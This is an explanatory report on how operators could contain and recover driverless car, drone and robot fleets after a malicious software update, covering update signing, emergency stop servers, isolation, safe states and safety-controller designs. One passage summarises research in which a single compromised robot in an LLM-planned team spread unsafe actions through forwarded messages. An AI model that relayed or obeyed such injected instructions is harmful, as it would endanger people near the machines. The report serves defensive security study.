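# Recovering AI-controlled robot and vehicle fleets after a compromised software update

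## Fleets, updates and what recovery has to restore

A robot or vehicle fleet is a group of machines, such as driverless taxis, delivery drones or warehouse robots, that one organisation runs together. Each machine carries an AI driver, which is the software, including trained models, that perceives the surroundings and decides how the machine moves. The operator's central systems, or fleet server, collect reports from the machines and send them commands and new software. Much of that software travels as over-the-air updates, which use a wireless network and need no workshop visit. In May 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled all 3,791 of its cars because they might drive into floodwater, but nobody had to take them off the road. Global News' *Waymo recalls entire driverless fleet to fix flood risk malfunction* reported that the cars could receive the new software on their ordinary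 visits to the depot.

An attacker who took control of that route could reach the same 3,791 cars. Recovery means making the fleet safe again for people to ride in and walk past. As of early December 2026, no public source documents a malicious update to a driverless fleet, so the evidence on recovery comes from engineering research, update standards, attacks on other kinds of fleet, and recalls for ordinary software faults.

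### From the developer to the brakes

A change to a driverless car's braking software begins with developers, usually at more than one company. Bhattacharjee and Shi (2025), in *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment*, note that different teams or suppliers may write the perception, prediction, planning and control modules, and that a fully self-driving prototype could run on more than 250 million lines of code. An attacker who inserts malicious code at this stage doesn't need to break any cryptography, because the company will later approve it along with its own code. The SolarWinds attack of 2020 worked this way. Attackers hid malware in an update to system-management software, and it affected several US government departments, according to Uptane (2021), a project that designs secure update systems for vehicles and cites the attack as a warning.

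Operators then test the new version by replaying recorded sensor data through it, running it in simulated traffic, and running it on real cars in "shadow mode", where it computes decisions that the cars do not carry out. Engineers design these tests to catch mistakes, so code written to stay inactive until a chosen date would probably pass them.

The company then signs the package. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The code comes with a manifest, which according to *Automotive HSMs* (2026) lists the version, the target ECU and a rollback counter. An ECU, or electronic control unit, is one of the small computers that run functions such as braking or steering. The counter lets the ECU refuse software older than what it already has. Anyone who steals the signing key can make updates that the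 cars will accept as genuine. Uptane therefore calls a single key a single point of failure, and its design splits signing among several keys, some of which stay offline.

Once signed, the update package is stored on the fleet server. Under Uptane, each car sends a signed list of the software its ECUs are running, and a repository called the Director selects what to install next. An intruder on the server who lacks the signing keys cannot introduce new braking code, but can still hold back a safety fix or try to get genuine packages installed in a harmful combination. Bhattacharjee and Shi give the example of a car whose software is all authentic, but whose brake system expects messages in one format while the updated planning module sends them in another.

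The network between server and car is the best-defended part of the update path, at least in theory. In *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates*, Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues (2025), from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars, used an automated prover to show that their update framework delivers only authentic, current software even if an attacker can intercept, inject and alter every message. The proof assumes the car already has a trustworthy root certificate, and it doesn't cover an attacker who holds the top-level keys or who compromised the software during development.

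In the car, one main computer receives the update package, checks it and passes it on. *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (Halder, Ghosal and Conti, 2019) describes this as the job of the telematics unit, which has the mobile connection. That connection can be a risk even when no update is being sent. The Norwegian bus operator Ruter tested two buses from the Chinese maker Yutong and found that a SIM card gave access to battery and power control. According to РБК-Україна's *Ваше авто під загрозою*, the maker or an outside hacker could in theory stop a bus remotely.

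The brake ECU comes last and should check an update itself before installing it. How thoroughly it can do so depends on its memory and processing power. Uptane lets weak ECUs do a "partial verification", which covers only a signature on some of the Director's metadata, and the Director's keys are kept online. An attacker who held those keys and controlled the car's main computer could easily get malicious software past such an ECU. In many ordinary cars, though, wireless updates don't reach the brakes. The eSync Alliance, an industry body with an interest in promoting remote updates, says in Business Motoring's *Software-defined vehicles risk cyberattack, safety systems cannot be fixed remotely* that only workshops can update many brake and steering controllers. This stops attackers from reaching those controllers through remote updates, but it also rules out repairing them remotely.

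If a malicious update compromises the planner, the planner could misuse the brakes even though the brake ECU's own software is unchanged, because the AI driver routinely commands the brakes through ordinary messages.

### Compromised and faulty updates

A compromised update is one that an attacker has altered, replaced or caused to be sent. A faulty update contains an unintentional error. Both can carry a valid signature, because a signature identifies who approved the code but doesn't verify how the code will behave.

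The closest recorded case to a compromised update of a vehicle fleet involved head units, the in-car computers that run music and navigation and partly control some vehicle functions. In June 2026 researchers at the security company Kaspersky found Android malware on them. Kaspersky's *The invisible passenger in your car* traces it to the legitimate update app in units running firmware from a company called DoFun. The app took instructions from a server and could be told to install programs that had never been on the device. The attackers wanted the cars' internet connections for advertising fraud and for relaying other people's traffic, and Kaspersky describes no interference with driving. DoFun says it has fixed the problem. The download addresses that Kaspersky lists are dated from November 2024 to June 2026, which suggests that the channel served malware for a year and a half before anyone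 noticed. These cars had human drivers. For driverless trucks, 110km.ru's *Могут ли хакеры реально перехватить беспилотный грузовик на трассе или сломать электрокар* (2026) calls interference with the data link a risk with no recorded incident.

A second malicious case involves drones, though it is easy to overstate. "1001" is modified firmware (a device's basic software) that Russian volunteers install on consumer drones from the Chinese company DJI for use in the war in Ukraine. It removes DJI's flight limits and helps against GPS spoofing. Service centres load it from special laptops called terminals, which fetch new versions from the volunteers' servers. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that in July 2025 intruders broke into those servers, put false messages on the terminals and shut the system down. The developers told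 users to disconnect their terminals and called the risk of malicious code extremely low. According to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, they later checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes.

This was an attack on distribution, and nobody has shown that a compromised update reached a drone. The only reassurance comes from the victims, who had reason to give it. Even so, the precaution was disruptive. Shakirov estimates that the network had been converting 500 to 560 drones a day, based on the developers' own figures, which some experts doubt. He also notes that nobody could remove "1001" once it was on a drone, so if the intruders had planted something, operators could not have restored DJI's software.

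The Jeep case involved no attacker. On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep sent an over-the-air update to its Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. Owners accepted it through a pop-up, and some of the vehicles then lost power while being driven. Bell (2025), in *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*, reports that engineers cancelled the update and on Saturday evening sent another, without a pop-up, that restored the previous version. Some dealers apparently did not know that an update had caused the breakdowns.

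*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which the manufacturer filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, traces the fault to new software for the telematics box. Incomplete communication between that box and the hybrid control processor could make the processor reset, and a reset while driving could cut drive power without warning. The recall covered 24,238 cars. By 14 October the regulator had more than 200 complaints, and the company knew of no accidents or injuries. The filing describes the interim fix as "an update to the backend policy", with the final remedy still in development.

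An update to a communications box had stopped the wheels from getting power. Fault records are useful for studying attacks mainly because they show which software can affect the physical machine by routes its designers did not intend, and how long a company takes to notice. Jeep took about a day, while owners were posting complaints on forums and social media. A company running empty robotaxis would not have owners' complaints to alert it.

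A software fix may not solve the problem it targets. Waymo changed its software after its cars passed stopped school buses, but reports of the same behaviour continued. Federal regulators are now examining whether the fix worked, in an inquiry covering nearly 2,900 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). A clean-up after an intrusion needs at least as much checking as a fix for an accidental bug.

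The records don't show how an attacker would complicate recovery. Rolling back to the previous version fixed the Jeeps, and The Drive pointed out that this was safe because the update had not patched anything critical. After an attack, the older version may contain the vulnerability the attacker used, and Uptane counts tricking an ECU into installing outdated software as an attack in itself. Jeep's engineers could also trust what the cars reported, but an attacker who controls the software can make it report that all is well.

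### Kinds of access to a machine that moves

Security staff who rebuild an office network after a break-in commonly restore access in stages, starting with the least dangerous. Read-only access lets the holder read sensors, logs and status without changing anything. Write access lets the holder make changes within set limits, such as moving an actuator or altering stored data. Privileged actions change what a machine may do or what it runs, and include installing software, changing keys or safety limits, and commanding other machines. In a driverless fleet, the AI driver, the human who assists from a control room and the fleet server may each have all three levels of access.

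| | AI driver | Remote operator | Fleet server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Reads lidar and wheel speed | Watches the car's cameras | Collects each car's location and software versions |
| Write access | Sets steering angle and brake pressure within limits | Sends a stopped car a path around a blocked lane | Marks a closed road on the car's map |
| Privileged action | Returns itself to driverless mode after a fault | Cancels a stop order | Installs a new version of the AI driver |

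A real change can fall into more than one of these categories. While Waymo worked on its flood problem, it tightened the weather limits on its cars and updated their maps, and Fox News' *Waymo vehicles 'putting American lives at risk,' source warns* reports that every vehicle had the change by 20 April 2026. The map update is write access. The weather limit is a privileged action because it alters the operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and traffic in which the car may drive itself. Waymo's order taking its cars off US freeways in November 2026, described in Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026), is also a privileged action. Both orders narrowed what the cars could do, but an attacker with the same permission could widen it.

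A break-in can also give someone several levels of access at once. In February 2026 an engineer named Sammy Azdoufal, trying to steer his own DJI robot vacuum with a games controller, accidentally gained access to about 6,700 of them. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* attributes this to weak access controls on the server, which gave him live video, floor plans and full remote control. The Ghost Robotics Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, had a similar flaw. Anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it and change its sensors without logging in. A separate flaw let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and prevent them from regaining control, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

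Restricting a file server to read-only access makes it about as safe as it can be, but the same restriction can make a moving vehicle more dangerous. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second, and if its AI driver is reduced to read-only access, the software can still detect the road but can no longer brake. A trusted person or system must therefore have some write access to the car before the rest is removed.

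### Software integrity and physical state

Recovering a fleet means restoring both the integrity of its software and the physical state of its machines, whereas recovering an office network involves only the software. Software integrity means that every ECU and every trained model is the version the operator meant to install, and that the attacker no longer holds keys or a way back in. Physical state covers where each machine is, whether it is moving, who is inside or nearby, and whether it has reached a safe state, such as landed or parked with its brakes held.

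Closing the attacker's route does not by itself restore the integrity of compromised devices. GL.iNet, a maker of internet routers, found in November 2026 that intruders had used its cloud service to install malware on customers' devices. It blocked the route the same day, but Cybernews' *Hackers infect GL.iNet routers and KVMs with malware* reports that the malware already on the devices stayed there, and that the company's own checks could miss it. An owner can take a router out of use while working out what to do, which may be harder with a robot or vehicle.

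The obvious software remedies can hurt people when applied to a vehicle. Shutting down a suspect AI driver, for example, may stop the car wherever it is. When software at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was shut down by accident, its contractors described the result as a sudden and dangerous stop, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. In Wuhan, a malfunction left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the road. Neither incident was an attack, but an operator who responded to one by switching off every AI driver at once could also leave cars blocking the road, with ambulances stuck behind them.

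Reinstalling clean software also requires physical conditions that a stranded car may not meet. Bhattacharjee and Shi say that a car may have to be parked with enough charge before it can take a critical update, and that some cars park underground, where the signal is poor. The Jeep repair needed the car to be switched on, with good mobile coverage, for at least ten minutes.

Moving stranded cars can also interfere with containing the attack. To get a car out of traffic, someone must let the suspect AI driver move it, let a remote operator steer it over a link that the attacker may also be using, or send a person to it. The first two options keep in use the software or link that the security team wants to shut off. Sending people is slow, and 100 stopped cars need many of them. Restarting a car to get it moving may also erase from its memory evidence of what the attacker did.

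Drones are the most constrained case because they cannot safely shut down in the air. A drone has to land before its battery runs out, and until it lands, onboard software must keep flying it, even if no one has confirmed that the software is clean.

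## Stopping the spread and bringing machines to a safe state

An operator who discovers a compromised update has to stop it from reaching more machines, block commands that could move the whole fleet, cut suspect machines off from healthy ones, and save the evidence. These steps come in roughly that order because delay in the early ones leaves more machines to repair. But the fleet keeps moving while the security team works, and the team may want to close a connection that could be used to bring a car or drone to a safe stop.

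### Freezing updates and fleet-wide commands

Freezing update distribution is the easiest step to justify because it doesn't change how moving machines operate. However, it doesn't help cars that have already installed the compromised package, and others may have downloaded it and be waiting to park before installing it. Cancelling those installations requires sending the cars a message, and the attacker may control the server that sends it.

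Fleet-wide commands need to be blocked separately, because an attacker can use them to do damage without installing anything. Zhang, Yi and Ren (2022) warn in *Systems and methods for managing a compromised autonomous vehicle server*, a US patent held by Beijing Voyager Technology, that a hacker who controls the server could send thousands of vehicles to one place, jamming traffic or trapping people there.

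The crude way to block such commands is to cut the link between the server and the cars. The Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026, which police attributed to a system failure, suggests what could follow. That evening, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the city's ring roads. According to a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars had lost contact with their cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy that halted each car where it was. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stalled cars being hit from behind. Police reported no injuries, but The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* describes passengers who hesitated to step out into heavy traffic, some reportedly stuck for nearly two hours.

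An operator that cuts its own link to shut out an attacker could cause the same problem, unless its cars can find a safe place to stop without help. A draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, would require the onboard system to handle a failed connection by itself.

Even a well-designed block on fleet-wide commands needs exceptions. Under California's April 2026 rules, local emergency officials can declare a zone that driverless cars must leave, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet out, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). An operator that has blocked every fleet-wide command cannot comply. It needs to let through a short list of orders, such as "pull over" and "leave this area", and the cars need a way to check who sent them.

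### A stop order from another server

If the attacker controls the fleet server, they may block the operator's stop order or follow it with an order to drive on. But if cars obeyed any stop order without checking it, anyone could halt the fleet.

The patent by Zhang and colleagues deals with this by adding an emergency server. At the factory, the manufacturer stores a public key in each car, in a fuse or in secure memory, so that nobody can change it later. A certificate authority holds the matching private key and vouches for the emergency server's public key by signing a certificate that contains it. The company splits the emergency server's private key into parts and gives them to different administrators, each part in its own hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys.

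When someone hacks the main server, the administrators unlock their parts of the signing key, and the emergency server combines them to sign a command. It sends the command to the cars with the certificate. Each car verifies the certificate with its factory key, then verifies the command with the emergency server's public key, which the certificate contains. The car obeys only if both checks succeed. The command can be a safety stop, in which the car drives to a place where it can stop, shuts down its motor and waits. It can also tell the car to disconnect from the main server and take orders from a backup server, so that service continues.

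The patent also lists signs that the main server has been hacked. Administrators may be locked out, many vehicles may head for the same location, or the cars' network logs may contain commands that nobody meant to send.

This is a sensible design against a hacked server, because stealing every key on the main server would not let an attacker forge an emergency order. However, an intruder already on the emergency server could copy the whole key when its parts are combined. The patent reports no trials, and its larger limitation is that it addresses a hacked server, whereas a compromised update changes the car. The factory key may be unalterable, but software in the car has to check orders against that key and act on the result. A malicious update that replaced this software could ignore a valid stop order, or acknowledge it and keep driving.

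Attackers can already stop a robot from responding to its owner. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes a demonstration in which Qu Shipei of the security firm Darknavy took over a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its controller, and on Qu's command it rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

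Remote staff cannot always step in and drive. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told US senators in February 2026 that the company's remote workers give guidance while the car stays in charge of driving, and that nobody can connect to a car and drive it remotely. SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026) focuses mostly on what an attacker could do through the guidance channel, but the arrangement also limits recovery. If the AI driver is compromised, Waymo's remote staff cannot steer the car to the kerb. They can tell it to stop, but they must rely on the compromised car to carry out the order.

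A stop that avoids the compromised software has to come from outside the machine. For cars, that may mean people at the scene disabling them one at a time. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says companies must now give emergency crews instructions for immobilising a car, disconnecting its power source and moving it out of the way.

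*Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026) proposes surrounding a hijacked drone with other drones. Many drones have a low-level collision-avoidance program that usually keeps running even when an attacker controls the higher-level commands. The defending drones position themselves so that this program pushes the hijacked drone back whichever way the attacker steers. The paper derives the exact geometric conditions under which a formation can hold the drone for one time step against every possible command, and some formations can also push it towards a chosen destination. This works only if the compromised update left the collision-avoidance program unchanged, and the defenders would not know whether it had when they took off.

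### Isolating machines from one another

Closing the server doesn't stop the spread if machines can infect each other directly. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several four-legged and humanoid Unitree robots. They warned that an infected robot could find others within radio range and take them over without human involvement. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Makris added that malware could secretly block a robot from installing new firmware, which would prevent the repair too. Their published attack only restarts the robot. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes.

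In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two further flaws in a Unitree humanoid, the G1 EDU. He limited his test of spread to two robots in one room. Unitree had corrected a check in its cloud service in July, which blocks the exact route he demonstrated. However, The Hacker News could not confirm which firmware version, if any, fixes the robots themselves (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Both findings come from researchers' own tests, and neither report describes an outbreak among robots in use.

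Ordering every robot back to base is risky if the malware can spread by radio, because a hundred suspect robots side by side in a warehouse are well within range of each other. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the company Alias Robotics, advises Unitree owners to use only isolated Wi-Fi networks and to disable Bluetooth. That is good advice before an infection, but afterwards malware may be able to turn the radio back on. The operator would do better to keep suspect machines well apart, or to cut their power once they can lose it safely.

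Harmful behaviour can also spread through ordinary messages, without any new software. In some experimental teams, robots plan their work with language models and send each other instructions. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026), researchers compromised one robot in such a team and counted 832 unsafe events, of which 61.5% came from forwarded messages and 38.5% directly from the compromised robot. An operator who isolates one robot therefore also has to find and discard the messages it has already sent.

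Network isolation can work quickly once somebody knows which machines to isolate. *Implementation of Dynamic Microsegmentation for a Multi-Robot Network* (2026) describes a test in which a script moved three robots marked as infected from a network segment for safe robots to one for malicious robots. The new firewall rules took effect within a single policy cycle, and the healthy robots kept working. The firewall then blocked the master controller from connecting to an infected robot. That is the right result against data theft, but if the robot is halfway across a warehouse, its owner can no longer tell it to stop. Isolation should come after the machine has reached a safe state, or it should leave open a narrow channel for a stop order and a status report.

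Operators may have only seconds to stop malware from spreading through a fleet. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, models the spread of malware between robots as an epidemic. If β is the rate at which an infected robot infects others, the operator has to detect the infection in less than 1/β. For example, if each infected robot infects another every 20 seconds on average, the operator has under 20 seconds to detect it. Isolation then has to reduce β by more than 90%. The survey proposes cutting off an infected robot within 10 seconds of detection and allowing at most one further infection in the first 30 seconds.

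These are targets for future systems, and the survey finds that current designs have no coordinated way to quarantine a fleet. Another survey, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), also ranks isolation between robots among the least developed defences. Ten seconds is too short for a manager to approve anything, so software would have to decide, and it would sometimes isolate healthy machines by mistake. Isolating a delivery robot on a pavement would be a nuisance, but isolating a drone in flight could cause a crash.

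### Saving the evidence

Investigators will want the malicious package, the server logs that show who published it and which machines fetched it, and a record of what those machines did afterward. Copying the server's records doesn't affect control of any vehicle, so it can start during the freeze. The copies should go somewhere the attacker can't reach.

Evidence inside the machines is harder to keep, because a restart can erase what a car holds in memory. Investigators therefore have a reason to leave a suspect car switched on after it has parked, but any malware then keeps running and the battery drains. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge over that holiday and blocked traffic in San Francisco. A car that is safely parked and isolated can perhaps stay on until someone copies its memory. If it could still drive off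 or infect other machines, leaving it on is a greater harm than losing the evidence.

Regulators will ask for records too. California now requires a report whenever a driverless car stops in a live lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. The report must include how long the car was stopped, any attempts to move it, and whether it was on rail tracks or in the way of an emergency vehicle. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, lost its California permit in 2023 after claims that it had misrepresented a crash to officials by pausing a video before the worst part. After a compromised update, even an honest company may have false records, because the malicious software could have written the car's logs. Street camera footage and location data from the mobile network are therefore useful.

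### When cutting the power is dangerous

A wheeled warehouse robot on a level floor stops when it loses power and is unlikely to do anything worse than block an aisle, but many other machines are safe only while a program controls them.

A car in the middle lane of a motorway at 100 km/h cannot safely just shut down. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the rate above which California counts an event as hard braking, it needs about 5.6 seconds and 77 metres to stop, and something has to steer it the whole way. In October 2021 a test car from the Chinese company Pony.ai hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The system had shut down because the software wrongly treated a harmless rounding error as a position error. Stopping in its lane would leave the motorway car in danger from the traffic behind, so it has to reach the shoulder or an exit, and for that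 it needs working cameras, planning and steering.

Pulling over isn't always right either. In the Cruise crash, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Before software moves a stopped car to a better place, it has to detect what is under and around the car.

Drones have even less room for error. If a multi-rotor drone's motors stop at a height of 50 metres, it hits the ground in about three seconds at roughly 110 km/h, ignoring air resistance. To land safely, it needs its motors, balance control and some estimate of its position.

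An industrial arm is harder to classify because losing power can stop the arm but release its load. Many arms have joint brakes that clamp when the power fails. A gripper that closes with a spring keeps hold of the load, but one that relies on electric suction or a powered clamp may drop it on whoever is below. The arm should put the load down under control before losing power.

| Machine | If the power goes now | Safe state | What must work until then |
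|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot on a level floor | Stops | Standing clear of exits | Brakes |
| Car in a motorway lane | Loses its driver at speed | Parked off the road, brakes held | Sensing, steering, brakes |
| Car already parked | Stays put | Its present one | Parking brake |
| Multi-rotor drone in flight | Falls | Landed away from people | Motors, balance, position |
| Arm holding a load | May freeze and drop the load | Load set down, joints braked | Grip and joint control |
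| Standing humanoid robot | Falls over | Sitting or lying down | Balance control |

The two rows for cars show that the same machine can be safe without power at one moment and unsafe at another. When a machine needs control, something trustworthy should control it until it is stationary and supported, and then the power can be cut. This is usually a safety controller, a small, separately verified program that can do nothing except keep the machine safe.

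Engineers and lawyers disagree about whether a car stopped in traffic has reached a safe state. Road-vehicle standards use the term "minimal risk condition", and Baidu's cars in Wuhan stopped on ring roads under a strategy with nearly that name. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has campaigned for four years for the standard to set a minimum requirement for what counts. He argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that pauses in a live lane, in a way no human driver would, arguably belongs in the class of vehicles that still need a person ready to take over. Operators should decide in their emergency plans whether stopping in traffic is acceptable, because "bring all cars to a minimal risk condition" could otherwise mean leaving them in the road.

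### The San Francisco power cut

The best-documented case of many robotaxis stopping at once happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. No attacker was involved, so the case provides evidence about traffic and staffing but little about security.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes first ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, so some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. The Voice of San Francisco reports Waymo's own count of 1,593 stoppages among the just over 800 cars that entered the blacked-out area between noon and 11 p.m. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one waited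 on hold for 53 minutes.

SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, lists at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car by hand. It also reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. (Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops as cars.)

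Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* says that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, and that most then pulled over and parked but 63 stopped in intersections. Waymo blames the backlog, which assumes the requests were getting through. Each explanation may be true of some cars. The difference matters when planning for an attack, because extra staff would clear a backlog but would not help a car with no connection.

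Waymo was slow to pause its service. At 4 p.m. it was still telling reporters that the service was running, and at 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted its chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine. The company paused the service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Its managers later attributed the delay to the power company's overly optimistic estimates of when the lights would return and to Waymo's protocol of getting riders to their destinations before ending the service. Waymo then told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Sending 800 cars back at once would have put them all on the same few streets, and one widely shared video already showed Waymos stuck outside a depot.

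Staffing limits how fast a fleet can stop. Waymo told the city that about 70 remote workers are available at any time for its entire fleet. If all 3,791 cars it recalled in May 2026 needed help at once, each worker would have about 54 to handle, and at two minutes a car the last would wait more than an hour and a half. Smith also noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers who handle each car separately may not see which one has to move first. California has since required companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, and Waymo has given its cars more information about power cuts so that they need less help.

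In a compromise, the company would have had to do all this with cars that might not follow the order to park.

### Stopping the whole fleet or part of it

Stopping only the affected machines is better if the operator knows which ones they are, but in the first hours it usually won't. The list of cars that received the update is on the fleet server, where an intruder may have edited it, and a car with dormant malicious code would behave normally. An operator who stops 200 cars based on that list could leave another 50 compromised cars on the road with passengers in them.

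Stopping the whole fleet also does harm, as it did in San Francisco and Wuhan, and it gives attackers an easier way to cause it. Someone who can't get malicious code into a single car might still fake enough evidence to make the company halt its own fleet. A stop can also last for months. Baidu's Wuhan service was suspended for about four months, and when it resumed in August 2026, ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) listed three districts where people could call a car.

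Regulators and companies have often used partial stops, though for reasons other than compromised software. In August 2023 California persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet after its cars repeatedly blocked roads and one collided with a fire engine. The state can now order limits on a fleet's size, location, speed or the weather it can drive in. In November 2026 Waymo, which had just taken its cars off freeways, paused its San Francisco service because of flooding. The flood pause affected only that city, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

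Those limits are matched to the hazard and wouldn't work for a compromised update. Floodwater affects one city, but the same software runs in all of them. Halving the fleet halves the number of suspect cars on the road but leaves each remaining car as dangerous as before. A useful boundary has to separate cars by the software they run. Pony.ai and WeRide, which are separate companies from Baidu, said their robotaxis were running normally after the Wuhan outage, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Within one company, the boundary might separate cars that still run an older version from the rest, if a record outside the attacker's reach confirms which cars those are.

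Without such a record, a robotaxi company should by default stop accepting new trips everywhere at once, then bring the cars in by stages. Cars on fast roads should leave them first, since a sudden failure there would do the most damage. Staggering the stops also keeps the queue for remote help short. Trips already under way should end at the nearest safe kerb. Waymo's practice of letting riders finish their journeys makes sense in a power cut, but in a compromise it keeps people inside a car whose driving software can't be trusted.

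Drone operators can hold every launch immediately but must choose landing places for the drones already in the air. Warehouse operators have the easiest choice because most of their robots are safe without power. They can stop all of them on weak evidence and lose a shift's work if the alarm is false.

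## Keeping a machine safe while its software cannot be trusted

A driverless car that has just installed a suspect update still needs something to steer and brake it until it has parked. Control engineers have worked on similar problems for about two decades, but they have usually assumed an attacker who breaks into a running controller through a network port. Most of their designs also assume that a clean copy of the software survives somewhere in the machine, but a compromised update may have overwritten that copy.

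### What recovery means in control engineering

*Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys 30 papers on machines and industrial plants under attack. It defines a "target physical state" as any state that satisfies a condition the designer has specified. For a car, the state might consist of its position along the road, position across the road and speed. If the hard shoulder lies 9 to 10 metres to one side of a reference line, "parked on the shoulder" means a sideways position between 9 and 10 metres and a speed of zero. Recovery starts when the car doesn't meet the condition and brings it, while it is running, to a state that does. The designer can also require the car to stay in such a state for a set time.

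This definition covers physical state but not software integrity, so a car parked on the shoulder counts as recovered even if its planner still contains the attacker's code.

Lu and colleagues call a recovery "shallow" if the machine keeps using its normal controller and "deep" if a dedicated recovery controller takes over. In one shallow method, software compares the readings from a car's four wheel-speed sensors, which should roughly agree on a straight road. If one sensor differs from the rest, the software gives it less weight and the usual controller keeps driving. This works when the attacker has corrupted a sensor reading. After a compromised update, however, the usual controller may itself be the attacker's program, and better data won't help, so the fleet operator needs deep recovery.

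### A simple controller beside a complex one

The classic form of deep recovery is the Simplex architecture. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) summarises it, Simplex pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple, verifiable backup called the safety controller. A monitor switches to the safety controller when the machine gets close to an unsafe region.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety system built on a small wheeled rover. One onboard computer runs two separate operating environments, and a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides up the processor, memory and ports, keeps them apart. The AI driver, a small neural network, runs on the side with the internet connection. The other side reads the lidar, controls the motors, and contains the monitor and the safety controller, so the AI driver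 can propose a speed but cannot send it to the wheels itself.

The safe side limits the rover to 1.5 metres per second when an obstacle is fairly near and to 1 metre per second when it is nearer, and stops the rover when the obstacle is closer still. A person has to acknowledge a stop before the AI driver gets control back. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe side triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack by doubling the AI driver's speed commands over the network. The safe side cut the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a collision.

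Nesti and colleagues concede that this may not count as a proper cyber-attack. It also hit only the side they had designed to be untrustworthy. A compromised update would defeat the design if the update system could write to both sides, or to the hypervisor between them. Fleet operators who rely on this design need to keep the safe side off the ordinary update channel or sign its updates with different keys.

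### Restarting before an attacker can do damage

Some machines lack the spare processing power and sensor ports to run a second controller all the time. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that uses a single computer and restarts it repeatedly. The method relies on reloading software from protected storage, which removes whatever an intruder has added, and on the machine's physical inertia, which means that even an attacker with full control needs time to put it in a dangerous state.

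Each cycle of their design runs as follows:

1. A separate hardware timer restarts the computer, which reloads its software from read-only storage.
2. The network, serial and debugging connections stay off. Only the sensors and actuators work. Abdi and colleagues call this period the secure execution interval.
3. The safety controller starts steadying the machine. Alongside it, another program calculates how long the machine could withstand hostile control from its present state.
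4. If the machine is too close to danger for any safe time to exist, the interval continues. The safety controller moves the machine further from danger and the program tries again.
5. Once the program finds a safe time, it sends it to the timer. The timer accepts one setting after each restart and ignores any others.
6. The outside connections and the main controller come back on, and the safety controller stops. The main controller runs until the timer restarts the computer.

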